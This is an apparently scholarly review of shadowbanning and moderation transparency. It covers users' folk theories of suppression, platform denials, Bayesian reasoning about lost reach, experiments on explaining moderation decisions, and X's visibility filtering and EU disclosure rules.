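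Facebook removed a transgender man's photos of transition-related surgery for nudity, although its rules make an exception for such photos. He reasoned that nobody could check every post by hand and that the automated system was evidently failing. A nonbinary Instagram user reported people who had filled the platform's new pronoun field with insults, but the platform took no action. This user decided that the company's support for trans people was a performance. Both had seen a company act against its stated rules or values, but only the Instagram user took this as a sign of what the company really cared about.

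All 24 participants thought that platforms were biased against marginalised users, which is unsurprising because the researchers had recruited people who disagreed with a removal. DeVito's earlier work had described folk theories that worsened people's view of a platform. In these interviews, a bad experience had usually worsened the participant's view already, and the theory then worsened it further. This supports the possibility, raised earlier in connection with distrust of AI companies, that distrust produces suspicion as well as the reverse. However, the participants were recalling the order of events from memory, so the study can't measure how much each direction contributes.

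Participants generally trusted their folk theories more than the published rules as a guide to behaviour. One saw no point in reading Instagram's guidelines because the company would only change them again. Many avoided words connected with their identity or replaced them with coded ones. Some used the platforms much less or left them.

This caution takes work. Kojah and colleagues combined a diary study with interviews of eight creators who were women, pole dancers, plus-size or LGBTQ+. The creators spent unpaid hours coping emotionally, helping one another and trying remedies that might have had nothing to do with the problem, but this did not remove the uncertainty or secure their incomes. For *Platform governance at the margins*, Duffy and Meisner interviewed 30 creators on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Twitch, also deliberately seeking out marginalised people and stigmatised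 subjects.

### Trying to prove it

Creators use several checks, each of which can catch some restrictions and mislead in other cases.

| Check | What it can catch | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a post's views with the creator's usual figures | A sudden fall | Views also fall when a post is dull or the previous one was unusually popular |
| Look for the post from a second account | Removal from search or hashtag pages | Feeds differ from reader to reader, so a missing post may be normal |
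| Ask friends whether they can see it | Complete hiding | Friends and followers may still see a post that strangers can't |
| Compare with a similar creator | A difference in how far posts travel | The two audiences, topics and posting times also differ |
| Use an online shadowban checker | The particular restrictions it tests for | A post can pass and still get fewer recommendations |

One of Mayworm and colleagues' participants suspected that Facebook was holding back political posts about trans issues and tested this by asking Facebook friends to like them. Few did, and the participant "vaguely attributed" the poor response to an overaggressive algorithm. But friends might have seen the posts and not liked them. To tell which explanation was right, the participant would have had to ask each friend whether the post had appeared, and then do the same for a post on a neutral subject.

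Workarounds can mislead in a similar way, because creators are most likely to try them after an unusually bad week, and the next week tends to be more ordinary whatever they do. If a creator whose views have collapsed starts writing "seggs" for "sex" and her next video does better, the new spelling will appear to have worked. She could check by alternating the two spellings over several weeks, but if her income depends on views, she has a strong reason not to post the version she believes will fail.

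### Conservatives and marginalised users

The CDT found that both Republicans and non-cisgender people, two groups that tend to disagree about what platforms should remove, included users who believed they had been shadowbanned. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users about removals, which people can report more reliably than hidden demotion. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* reports that participants in these three groups had lost posts and accounts more often than other participants.

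The groups lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation, content about Covid, and material that was offensive or that the platform had judged offensive. Much of it had broken the site's rules. Transgender participants often lost posts about trans and queer issues, or posts that the platform had labelled as adult content although they followed the guidelines. Black participants frequently lost posts about racism and racial justice. A conservative and a trans user could both be right that platforms removed more posts from people like them, but the conservative's posts were probably removed under a rule that applied to everyone and affected some groups more, while the trans user's were more often removed under a rule that the platform had misapplied or left vague. These data are self-reported, and users may describe their own posts favorably. Many conservatives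 would also say that the misinformation rule was biased against them.

Researchers have found plausible reasons for moderation errors against minorities. Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship?* mentions badly drafted policies, biased training data and software that can't follow cultural context, such as a slur that a group uses about itself. The same review finds little evidence that platforms over-moderate conservatives. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *False Accusation* (2021) examines individual cases and the available data and calls the claim of anti-conservative censorship false. But the data available to outsiders seldom cover demotion, and a review of bans and removals can't rule out a small ranking bias in either direction.

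NewsBusters' *Big Tech Methods Change — BUT Secondhand Effects of Censorship Remain* presents counts by the Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group. For 2024 it lists 781 cases of censorship on X, formerly Twitter, of which 428 were Community Notes, the corrections that users write and attach to other people's posts. The group estimates that the cases on X kept people from seeing alternative views 2.2 billion times. More than 99% of that total comes from Community Notes, including several on posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, who has over 200 million followers. Because a note leaves the post up, the total reflects the size of Musk's following and is little evidence that anyone hid posts from users.

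Earlier accusations of shadowbanning drew on a real incident in 2018, when Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, including the congressmen Jim Jordan, Mark Meadows and Matt Gaetz. Twitter later called it a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum. According to Nicholas, many conservatives already believed that Twitter was suppressing them, and the news gave the belief credibility. Donald Trump complained of shadowbanning in his speech on 6 January 2021.

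Far more people believe that platforms censor politics than believe a platform has hidden them personally. In June 2020, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,708 American adults, and nearly three-quarters thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views the sites found objectionable (Vogels, Perrin and Anderson, *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints*, 2020). When Pew asked again in 2024, 83% thought so. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to agree, but most people in both parties did. Pew's wording differs from the CDT's, but the gap between 83% and the CDT's 9% is so wide that most people must have got the idea from the news, politicians or other users rather than from their own view counts.

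These people don't necessarily trust anyone else instead. In 2024 FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, and the polling firm Ipsos found that 64% of Americans didn't trust social media companies to decide fairly what to allow on their sites, and the same share didn't trust the government to do so.

### Denials and "black box gaslighting"

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "shadowbanning is not a thing". The communication scholar Kelley Cotter used his words as the title of a 2023 article based on interviews with Instagram influencers and on their online discussions. The article describes "black box gaslighting", which means leading people to doubt their own perceptions of an algorithm they can't inspect.

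Cotter's argument starts from the common assumption that a platform knows its own algorithm best. Suppose an influencer correctly notices that her posts have vanished from hashtag pages and tells other people, but the company replies that it doesn't hide posts in this way. She can't produce the code or the logs, so journalists, sponsors and perhaps she herself have reason to take the company's word over hers. Her criticism loses its force even though it was correct and the company never refuted it. Cotter regards this as an obstacle to holding platforms accountable that is separate from secrecy, because secrecy only withholds information, while a false denial also discredits the information that users have gathered.

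Before Mosseri's remark, Instagram had apologised to pole dancers and admitted that it had restricted some hashtags and content, as the dancers had suspected, Kojah and colleagues recount. The people whom Karizat and colleagues interviewed believed that TikTok held back videos because of their makers' looks or class, and for a time the company had written rules to that effect. In 2020 The Intercept published leaked instructions telling TikTok's moderators to keep videos out of the main feed if they showed people with "ugly facial looks" or "abnormal body shape", or dilapidated housing. TikTok said that it had dropped these rules.

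Companies can also issue denials that are true in a narrow sense. Twitter wrote on its help pages, "Simply put, we don't shadow ban! Ever," but acknowledged that it ranked tweets from "bad-faith actors" lower. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, was more forthcoming in 2022, saying that Facebook had no policy of shadowbanning but that people probably used the word for its demotions. Facebook doesn't tell publishers when it has demoted their pages, saying they would use the details to get around demotion.

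Cotter's case is strongest when influencers report what they observe. An influencer who says her post is missing from a hashtag page is reporting something she can see, and a company that denies this is mistaken. "Instagram is burying me because I'm a pole dancer" is an inference about cause and motive, and it can be wrong even when the post really is missing. A blanket denial rejects both the observation and the inference, which may be why it causes so much resentment. The word "gaslighting" also suggests an intent to confuse. Cotter's evidence from influencers can show that they feel confused and discredited, but not whether an executive meant to mislead them or was sincerely using the definition from 2001.

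### Ordinary reasons for lost reach

A platform could reply to Cotter that most creators who suspect a shadowban are mistaken, so a company that denied every suspicion would usually be right. The Reddit data support this, since nearly everyone who asked the forum's bot was not hidden. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, found that shadowbans were relatively rare on Twitter, and Ibrahim and Girmay found no sign that TikTok moderately or heavily suppressed either side of two political disputes.

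Views vary widely from post to post even when a platform does not intervene. A few videos do extremely well and most do modestly, so a creator who compares each new video with her best will often think her views have collapsed. Companies also change ranking for everybody at once, and a change that favours video over photos will hurt a photographer whatever her politics. The sociologist Stephen Barnard told Rekdal that distrust and secrecy together lead creators to see each post that fails to catch on as further evidence of suppression.

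However, a platform that shadowbans hardly anyone overall could still hide a large share of a small group, such as pole dancers. Reddit's bot reported only whether the site had hidden a whole account and which posts it had removed, so it couldn't have detected the partial demotion that worries people on Instagram and TikTok. The reply therefore justifies doubt about a typical creator's suspicion, but less doubt when the creator belongs to a group that the platform has admitted restricting.

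### Two creators and the same fall in views

A calculation shows why reasonable people can disagree here. Bayes' rule states how strongly someone should believe a claim after seeing new evidence, given how strongly they believed it before. In this case:

chance of suppression after the fall = (prior belief × chance of such a fall if suppressed) ÷ (the same product + chance of no suppression × chance of such a fall anyway)

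In this example with illustrative numbers, Ana and Ben both see their views drop from 10,000 to 4,000. Ana knows nobody who has had trouble with the platform and initially thinks there is a 5% chance that it is suppressing her. Ben belongs to a group that the platform once apologised to, and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is suppressing him. Both think a fall this large would happen 80% of the time if the platform were suppressing them and 20% of the time if it weren't.

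For Ana, the rule gives (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 17%. For Ben, it gives (0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%. They saw the same evidence and gave it the same weight, but Ana still thinks she probably had a bad week, while Ben is fairly sure he has been targeted.

The company then announces that it doesn't shadowban anyone. Both creators assume a 95% chance that it would say this if it were suppressing them, because it wants to avoid a scandal, and the same chance if it weren't, because the denial would be true. After the denial, Ben's estimate is (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.95). The 0.95 cancels, so he stays at 80%, and Ana's estimate doesn't change either.

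| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in views | 5% | 50% |
| After the fall | 17% | 80% |
| After a denial that the company would issue either way | 17% | 80% |
| After a denial that a guilty company would issue only 60% of the time | 12% | 72% |

The last row covers creators who give the company some credit for honesty, and Cotter's worry applies to them. If Instagram really was restricting Ben, his trust in the company has moved him further from the truth, lowering his confidence that he was restricted from 80% to 72%. A creator who expects the company to deny the restriction whether or not it is true loses no confidence in what he saw, although he may still fail to convince a journalist who trusts the company more than he does.

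The 20% chance that views fall without suppression matters as much as the starting belief. A creator who has forgotten how often this happens might put the chance at 2%, and the rule would then take her from Ana's 5% starting point to about 68%. Platforms could correct that mistake by showing creators how widely views usually vary for accounts like theirs, which would reveal nothing useful to spammers. Suchow and colleagues, who used the same kind of reasoning to model Reddit users' suspicions, point out that an operator can change what users expect by announcing whether it uses shadowbans, without changing the platform. In the example, though, such an announcement helps only if users think the company would have said something different had the facts been different.

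A notice about the creator's own account could be more persuasive. Since December 2022, Instagram has let users check whether it has made their posts or profile ineligible for recommendation, and appeal if so. Suppose such a page reported no restriction to 95% of unrestricted creators and to only 10% of restricted ones. A clean result would lower Ben's estimate of the chance that he is restricted from 80% to 30%, and Ana's from 17% to 2%. But if Ben thinks the company would show him a clean page whatever it had done, he will treat it as another denial and stay at 80%. To persuade him, someone other than the company would have to compare the page with the ranking records.

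None of the creator studies asked about AI companies, and people may react differently to a claim about a model they have only read about than to a threat to their income. The same reasoning still applies to safety claims. If the public thinks a company would call its new model safe whether or not it was, saying so should not change anyone's mind. An outside tester's finding can change people's minds if they think the tester would have published a bad result.

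## Experiments on telling users how a decision was made

Companies usually hope for several benefits at once when they explain their moderation decisions. Suppose a site takes down a cook's video about sharpening knives and sends her a notice citing its rule on weapons. She may judge the decision fair, come to trust the company, and understand the rule well enough to predict which of her next videos would break it. If she had thought the site was holding back her videos because of her politics, she may also give up that belief.

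Any of these can happen without the others. The cook may understand the rule and think it absurd, or accept this removal and still believe that the company is hiding her other videos. If she learns that an employee watched the video before removing it, she may understand the process better but also think a personal grudge more likely. The same distinctions apply to someone whose chatbot refuses a request. Most experiments measure only one or two of these effects, and a success on one is often mistaken for a success on all four.

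### Disappointed students and three amounts of information

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) begins with an incident in a large university class. Each teaching assistant had marked the homework of some students, and those with harsh markers complained. The instructor calmed them by promising to correct the grades statistically, but then published the original grades alongside the corrected ones, and the students were upset again.

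To test this pattern, Kizilcec ran an experiment with 103 people taking an online course on Coursera. Each student wrote an essay, graded it, and graded several classmates' essays. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades and corrected for graders who were too harsh, too easy or inaccurate. It treated every essay the same way, but Kizilcec randomly assigned students to three groups that learned different amounts about it. The first group saw their grade, described as the one their peers had given. The second also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for graders' bias and accuracy. The third read all of this and saw each classmate's original grade and how the algorithm had changed it.

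Kizilcec counted students as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received. The trust score, from 0 to 6, averaged four answers: how well students understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly.

| What students saw | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
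| Grade only (39 students) | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and a description of the adjustment (34) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and classmates' original grades (30) | 2.77 | 3.89 |

In the groups that saw the least and the most information, disappointed students scored about one standard deviation below the others (d = 1.01 and 1.08; by convention, 0.8 counts as a large difference). The middle group had no such gap. Averaged over all students, the amount of information had no significant effect, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed these differences.

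Kizilcec explained the middle group's result with the idea behind Tyler's work, that people can accept a bad outcome from a procedure they consider just. Disappointed students learned from the description that someone had thought about harsh graders and done something about them. Students who also saw their original grades may have turned their attention back to the outcome and become angry with the classmates who gave them low marks, whatever the algorithm did next. The extra detail may also have confused them, since they rated their own understanding lower than the middle group did. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

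Several features of the study limit what a platform can learn from it. The groups were small, and only some students in each were disappointed. Part of the gap between satisfied and disappointed students closed because satisfied students in the middle group reported less trust than satisfied students who saw only a grade (3.70 against 4.18). That drop may be chance, but it accounts for about two-fifths of the narrowing. The score also mixes understanding, fairness and trust, and the trust question was about classmates rather than Coursera. The middle text raised disappointed students' trust without improving the grading, so an equally soothing description of a worse algorithm might have worked just as well.

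People can also come to understand an algorithm better without trusting it more. In an online experiment with 199 people, some explanations of a university admissions algorithm improved people's understanding of it. Their trust in its decisions did not depend on which explanation they used or how well they understood the algorithm.

FeedVis, the program that showed Facebook users their missing posts, seems to show the opposite, since seeing individual cases reassured many people. But the hidden posts were mostly trivial, so seeing them gave users a reason to think the filter had chosen sensibly. The original grades gave disappointed students no such reason.

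### Explanations for removed posts on Reddit

Unlike students, who expect a grade, people who post on Reddit may not know that anyone has judged their post. Volunteer moderators run each community under its own rules, and many remove posts without notifying the user. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) collected random recent posts, waited three hours for moderators to act, and wrote to the users whose posts had been removed. About 8% replied, giving 907 usable responses.

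About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. The roughly 40% who said they had received an explanation judged the removal fairer than others did (standardised coefficient 0.38) and were slightly more willing to post in the community again (0.09). Believing that a person rather than a bot had written the explanation made no detectable difference, but explanations that gave respondents new information were associated with higher ratings of fairness.

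These results are correlational. Moderators choose when to explain, and they may explain most often when a removal is easy to defend. Also, 42% of respondents learned of the removal only from the researchers' invitation to the survey. Few of them can have received an explanation, and they answered soon after getting unwelcome news. The regression that compares explained and unexplained removals adjusts for age, education, gender and history on Reddit, but not for whether people already knew of the removal. Some of the apparent benefit of an explanation may therefore come from having had time to get over the removal.

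Among survey respondents who had noticed a community's rules, those who had read them before posting judged the removal of their post less fair (coefficient −0.31). The paper's abstract suggests the opposite, but the regression and the discussion both show the negative result. Someone who has read the rules and tried to follow them has more reason to feel wronged when the post is removed. But respondents who found the rules clear tended to judge the removal fairer.

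As in Kizilcec's study, expectations mattered. Only 13% of respondents had suspected that moderators would remove the post, and those who had were considerably more likely to call the removal fair.

Respondents' written comments come closest to the suppression belief. Many whose political posts had been removed without notice concluded that the moderators were biased, and one complained of being "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions." Jhaver and colleagues did not check whether such suspicions were right, and a single survey can't show whether an explanation would have dispelled them. Respondents were also judging volunteer moderators, and may have had no complaint against the company that runs Reddit.

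### What users do afterwards

Willingness to post again is only an intention, so researchers have also studied users' behaviour. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who had received explanations had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business describes a similar pattern among about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities, who broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if it came with an explanation or guidelines. They also seemed to learn from other people's removals.

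*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) uses 85.5 million posts from two large communities to study how explanations for removed posts affect onlookers. The researchers matched users who had seen an explanation under someone else's removed post in June 2022 with users who had seen none. Those who had seen one later posted and interacted more. Matching makes the two groups alike on what the researchers could record, but not on everything that leads someone to read the comments under a removed post.

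All of this evidence is observational, and people who have just broken a rule may behave better next time whether or not anyone corrects them. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, tried to address this problem by using the delay between a comment and its removal in ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debate. They found that removal had both promise and limits as a way to improve conduct.

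A fall in later removals also doesn't show what users believe. The cook may have learned the rule or stopped posting anything risky. Or she may think the site is biased against her and be disguising her words, as some creators do. All three would look like better compliance, although in the last case she believes more strongly that the site is suppressing her.

Platforms could settle some of these questions by randomising explanations, since they already run larger trials than any university can. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, each with 100,000 users. Making offensive content less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited or how much they read or posted, including offensive posts. But these trials didn't randomise explanations. Users who suspect their posts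 are being demoted may also keep posting as before, so the results don't show that nobody felt suppressed.

### Whether it matters who decides

An explanation may also identify who made the decision. Facebook refers some disputed removals to its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, and some reformers have proposed juries of ordinary users. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to such arrangements, using nine real, highly contentious Facebook posts about hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. Each of 93 American Facebook users saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. The researchers randomly assigned a post to each decision-maker and randomly varied whether the post stayed up or was removed.

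For each decision, participants answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the decision-maker and whether it should have the authority to decide. The answers added up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25. Expert panels scored 1.7 points above juries and 1.8 above algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to score higher than experts because juries bring democratic representation. The other differences, including the one between experts and contractors, were too small to distinguish from chance. When participants compared all four decision-makers directly, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, but 30% chose it as the most trustworthy, compared with 41% for the experts.

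Agreement with the decision mattered more than any of this. One step up the agreement scale added almost 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between the experts and the algorithm. So a participant who wanted a post to stay up would tend to give a higher score to a jury that kept it than to an expert panel that removed it.

This seems to contradict Tyler, whose study of people who had dealt with courts found that fair procedure mattered much more than a favourable outcome. But Tyler's respondents had been through a procedure and could say whether anyone had listened to them. Pan and colleagues changed only a short description of who had decided, and showed it to people with no stake in the post. They found that this description had little effect, but they did not test how much people would value a hearing.

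People who work in moderation have run into the same limit. One practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) observed that better detection often doesn't lead people to think the decisions are better. Another didn't expect everyone to agree, but hoped that users acting in good faith would respect rulings they disliked if the process and outcome were defensible. An appeal is the most obvious way to give users a voice, but none of the experiments described here let anyone appeal.

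The result for expert panels is mildly encouraging for AI testing institutes and external evaluators, which resemble such panels more than juries. But applying it to AI is a large extrapolation. Participants could read a Facebook post and judge it for themselves, while few people can judge whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. Most people may instead rely on their existing opinion of the company, a possibility that experiments on AI audits test more directly.

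### When disclosure lowers trust

The clearest recent experiments in which disclosure backfired come from advertising. Brands can hide replies under their own adverts on social media, and platforms differ in how easily readers can find out. In a Harvard Business School working paper, *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, Park and De Freitas (2026) showed 800 American women an advert for a hair dryer from an invented brand. Some participants saw replies insulting the brand, while others saw a version in which the brand had hidden those replies. For half of each group, the page also had a section for hidden replies, modelled on X's, which displayed the insulting replies if the brand had hidden them and otherwise stated that the post had no hidden replies. Participants then rated their trust in the brand and in the platform from 0 to 100.

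| | Trust in brand: attacks hidden | Trust in brand: nothing hidden | Trust in platform: attacks hidden | Trust in platform: nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page gave no information about hiding | 53.7 | 44.9 | 50.9 | 45.5 |
| Page disclosed any hidden replies | 41.1 | 52.3 | 40.9 | 51.2 |

When participants could not tell that the brand had hidden the insults, hiding them raised trust in both the brand and the platform. When the page disclosed that they had been hidden, hiding them lowered trust in the brand by 11 points (d = 0.54) and in the platform by 10 (d = 0.45). Participants in both disclosed groups had read the same insults, so they were reacting to the brand's attempt to conceal them. The platform lost trust even though it had revealed the practice, and Park and De Freitas suggest that people may blame a platform for letting brands manipulate them. A company that knew of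 this result would have a commercial reason not to disclose such practices.

Disclosure did not always reduce trust. When the brand had hidden nothing, trust in the platform was about six points higher if the page stated this than if it gave no information, although the researchers didn't test that difference. As in the example of Ana and Ben, the message that nothing was hidden could reassure people because a brand that had hidden replies would have had a different message on its page.

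The brand's motive also seems to matter. In a second experiment, with 1,173 women, the hidden comments were offensive but had nothing to do with the brand. This time, disclosure did not reverse the benefit of hiding them, and trust in the platform was about four points higher when the brand had hidden the comments. People apparently accept a brand's removal of abuse more readily than its removal of criticism of itself, even when that criticism is abusive. That fits the CDT's survey, in which most users accepted shadowbanning in some cases.

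In a further experiment, the brand announced its own moderation policy instead of leaving the platform to reveal what the brand had hidden. Moderation still increased people's intention to buy. But the policy referred to respectful conversation and harmful language, and participants may not have realised that it covered attacks on the brand itself. A published rule can thus protect a company's reputation partly by leaving out the damaging part. People who read the policy trust the brand more than people who see the hidden replies, even though they know less about what it hides.

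A fall in trust after disclosure therefore does not prove that the disclosure failed. By O'Neill's distinction, if the brand was misleading its customers, those who trusted it less were judging it more accurately. Disclosure does harm when it lowers trust in a trustworthy system, which may have happened with the students who saw their classmates' original grades.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what users already believe. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) examined people's reactions to explanations of a machine-learning system. Transparency helped those who had no idea how the system worked, but it could undermine the confidence of those who already had a theory, because they fixated on its flaws. This may also be why FeedVis ended well for so many people, since most of its participants had no theory of the filter. Creators who think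 a platform is suppressing them do have a theory, and they may search an explanation for mistakes.

Doubt caused by a disclosure doesn't necessarily spread. In a nationally representative survey experiment with 3,861 people, labelling a news article about a proposed policy as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy and readers' interest in the policy, but did not change support for the policy or increase general concern about online misinformation. This is only weak evidence against the worry that distrust of an AI company spreads to its overseers, because doubting one article is much less serious than deciding that a company lies.

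### Whether explanations end suppression beliefs

In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) report an online experiment comparing different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed. Every kind of explanation made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them determine whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

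A person who feels better able to judge bias may decide that the feed is biased, so the result doesn't show that explanations reduce suspicion. Users also can't learn from a general account of the algorithm whether it demoted one of their posts. Rader and colleagues' participants found it harder to judge particular results, which are what creators argue about. Publishing ranking code, as X has done, has the same limitation.

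| Study | Who or what decided which explanation people got | Understanding | Fairness | Trust | Suppression belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | Chance | Part of a combined score | Part of a combined score | In classmates, as part of the score | Not measured |
| Jhaver and colleagues, survey | Moderators | Whether the explanation was informative | Yes | Not measured | Only in written comments |
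| Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert | Moderators | Indirectly, through later removals | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rader and colleagues | Chance | Yes | Whether output seemed correct and sensible | Not measured | Only whether people could judge bias |
| Pan and colleagues | Chance | Not measured | Yes | In the decision-maker | Not measured |
| Park and De Freitas | Chance | Not measured | Not measured | In the brand and platform | Not measured |

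Experiments on the general public would have trouble filling the last column even if they included the question. If 9.2% of users believe that a platform has shadowbanned them, as the CDT found, a sample the size of Pan and colleagues' would include about nine of them. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 92, or 23 for each of four explanations.

A better experiment would start with people who already suspect a platform. Researchers could recruit several thousand creators whose view counts had recently fallen and ask how likely they thought it was that the platform was restricting them. They would then randomly assign each creator to receive nothing, the published rules, a report on her own account, or the same report after an outsider had checked it against the platform's records. A few weeks later, they would repeat the question and ask separately about the rule, the fairness of the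 decision and trust in the company.

Researchers would need the platform's cooperation, because the results would mean little without knowing which creators it had restricted. An explanation that persuaded everyone they were unrestricted would look like a success in a survey, but it would mislead the creators whose suspicions were correct. The best explanation would lower suspicion among unrestricted creators and raise it among restricted ones, even if average trust in the company fell.

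## X: publishing the ranking code and showing users their labels

An experiment on creators who suspect they have been restricted would need a platform willing to reveal which creators it has actually restricted. X, formerly Twitter, has moved further in that direction than most large platforms. It denied for years that it shadowbanned anyone. In August 2026 it published much of the code that limits how widely posts are shown, and it began letting some users download a record of the restrictions on their own posts. Outsiders had measured some of these restrictions years earlier, so the company's statements can be compared with independent figures.

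### What Twitter denied and what outsiders counted

In July 2018, after its search bar had stopped suggesting several prominent Republicans, Twitter published a blog post denying that it shadowbanned users. It defined shadowbanning as making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except its author, without the author's knowledge, and blamed the missing names on a bug that it had fixed.

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested that explanation from outside. In April 2020 their software visited more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and looked for three restrictions:

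- a suggestion ban, when the search bar never suggests the account;
- a search ban, when the account is missing from search results even if someone types its exact name;
- a ghost ban, when other users see a notice that a tweet is unavailable in place of the tweet.

They counted an account as shadowbanned if at least one of these applied. An account that failed a test was less visible at that moment, so the method shouldn't produce false alarms. But it can't detect demotion in a ranked feed, so it probably undercounts restrictions.

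The researchers started with four kinds of account and followed their replies and retweets outward, so most of the people they tested were contacts of the starting accounts. The share of restricted accounts averaged 0.50% around members of the French parliament, 0.74% around celebrities, 1.97% around suspected bots and 2.34% around randomly chosen users. Suggestion bans were the most common, with 41,071 cases, although Twitter said it had fixed this problem two years earlier. There were 23,219 search bans and 3,681 ghost bans.

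In the CDT's 2022 survey, 4.1% of Twitter users believed the platform had shadowbanned them during the past year. The survey question covers a year and the crawl covers one month, so users' suspicions weren't wildly out of proportion to the number of restrictions. But nobody knows whether the users who suspected a shadowban were the ones restricted.

Restricted accounts were clustered, whereas a bug striking at random would have spread them evenly. Around randomly chosen users, 17% of a restricted account's contacts were also restricted, compared with 2% of an unrestricted account's contacts. Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that the bug explanation was statistically unlikely.

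The crawl makes isolated accidents implausible, but it can't distinguish a deliberate policy from a systematic mistake. Twitter had blamed a system that judged accounts partly by how other people interacted with them. A fault in such a system would produce clusters of affected accounts, and so would a deliberate rule against spam rings. X still uses signals of this kind. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* lists whom a user follows, and who has blocked or muted them, among the things that affect ranking.

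Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested a random sample of about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were relatively rare. They counted both outright hiding and "downtiering", which pushes a user's replies further down a conversation. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified accounts were less likely. Twitter was also more likely to downtier replies from accounts that posted offensive tweets or tweets about politics, whether left-wing or right-wing. This could lead both conservatives and progressives who argue about politics to believe that Twitter is suppressing their side, because they may see their own replies sink without noticing that their opponents' replies do too.

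*Revealing The Secret Power*, a later study by Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, used the view counts that X now displays, which can reveal demotion that a search test would miss. Posts linking to other websites got far fewer views, whatever their political leaning. An activist who links to her party's website could mistake this for a penalty on her politics.

### The Twitter Files

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon gave a group of journalists access to its internal records, which they published as the Twitter Files. In December one of them, Bari Weiss, described a practice that staff called "visibility filtering" and published screenshots of the tags on internal account pages. The conservative commentator Dan Bongino had been on a "Search Blacklist", and the activist Charlie Kirk's account carried the tag "Do Not Amplify". Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who had opposed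 Covid lockdowns, was on a "Trends Blacklist".

Weiss presented the tags as proof that Twitter had misled the public. Kayvon Beykpour, Twitter's former head of product, who had co-written the 2018 denial, objected that she was treating any reduction in reach as a shadowban. He had a case under Twitter's narrow definition. Bongino's followers could still see his tweets, and the company had already acknowledged ranking some users lower. But Twitter had removed Bongino from search without telling him, which was a shadowban by Leerssen's definition, since that covers any sanction the person affected can't detect.

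Twitter had also said in 2018 that it certainly didn't shadowban people for their political views. The Files don't settle this, because Weiss published selected examples and no totals. An outsider checking for political bias would need the full list of tagged accounts, including comparable left-wing ones, and the reason for each tag. Neither the old managers nor Musk has published that list.

The Twitter Files showed that staff could restrict individual accounts, so users who imagined an employee restricting theirs were describing something Twitter could do. However, employees probably did not impose most of the tens of thousands of restrictions that Le Merrer and colleagues detected.

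Musk kept the practice of restricting tweets' reach. In November 2022 he announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", and the company made it official the following April. Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* introduced visible labels on restricted tweets, initially only on those that might break the company's rule on hateful conduct. Users whose tweets were labeled could submit feedback, but Twitter did not guarantee a reply or restored reach.

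According to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, many conservatives thought Twitter was holding them back before Musk took over, while critics now accuse him of boosting himself and his allies and restricting their opponents. The suspicion seems to depend partly on who runs the platform.

### A legal right to reasons

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a post because they consider it illegal or against their rules. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026), a legal analysis by the blogger Clayton Bax, points out that the law's preamble explicitly counts demotion and shadowbanning as restrictions. Platforms don't have to give reasons for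 restricting deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so they can restrict some spammers without telling them why. They also don't have to explain ordinary ranking decisions, such as showing a dull post to few people.

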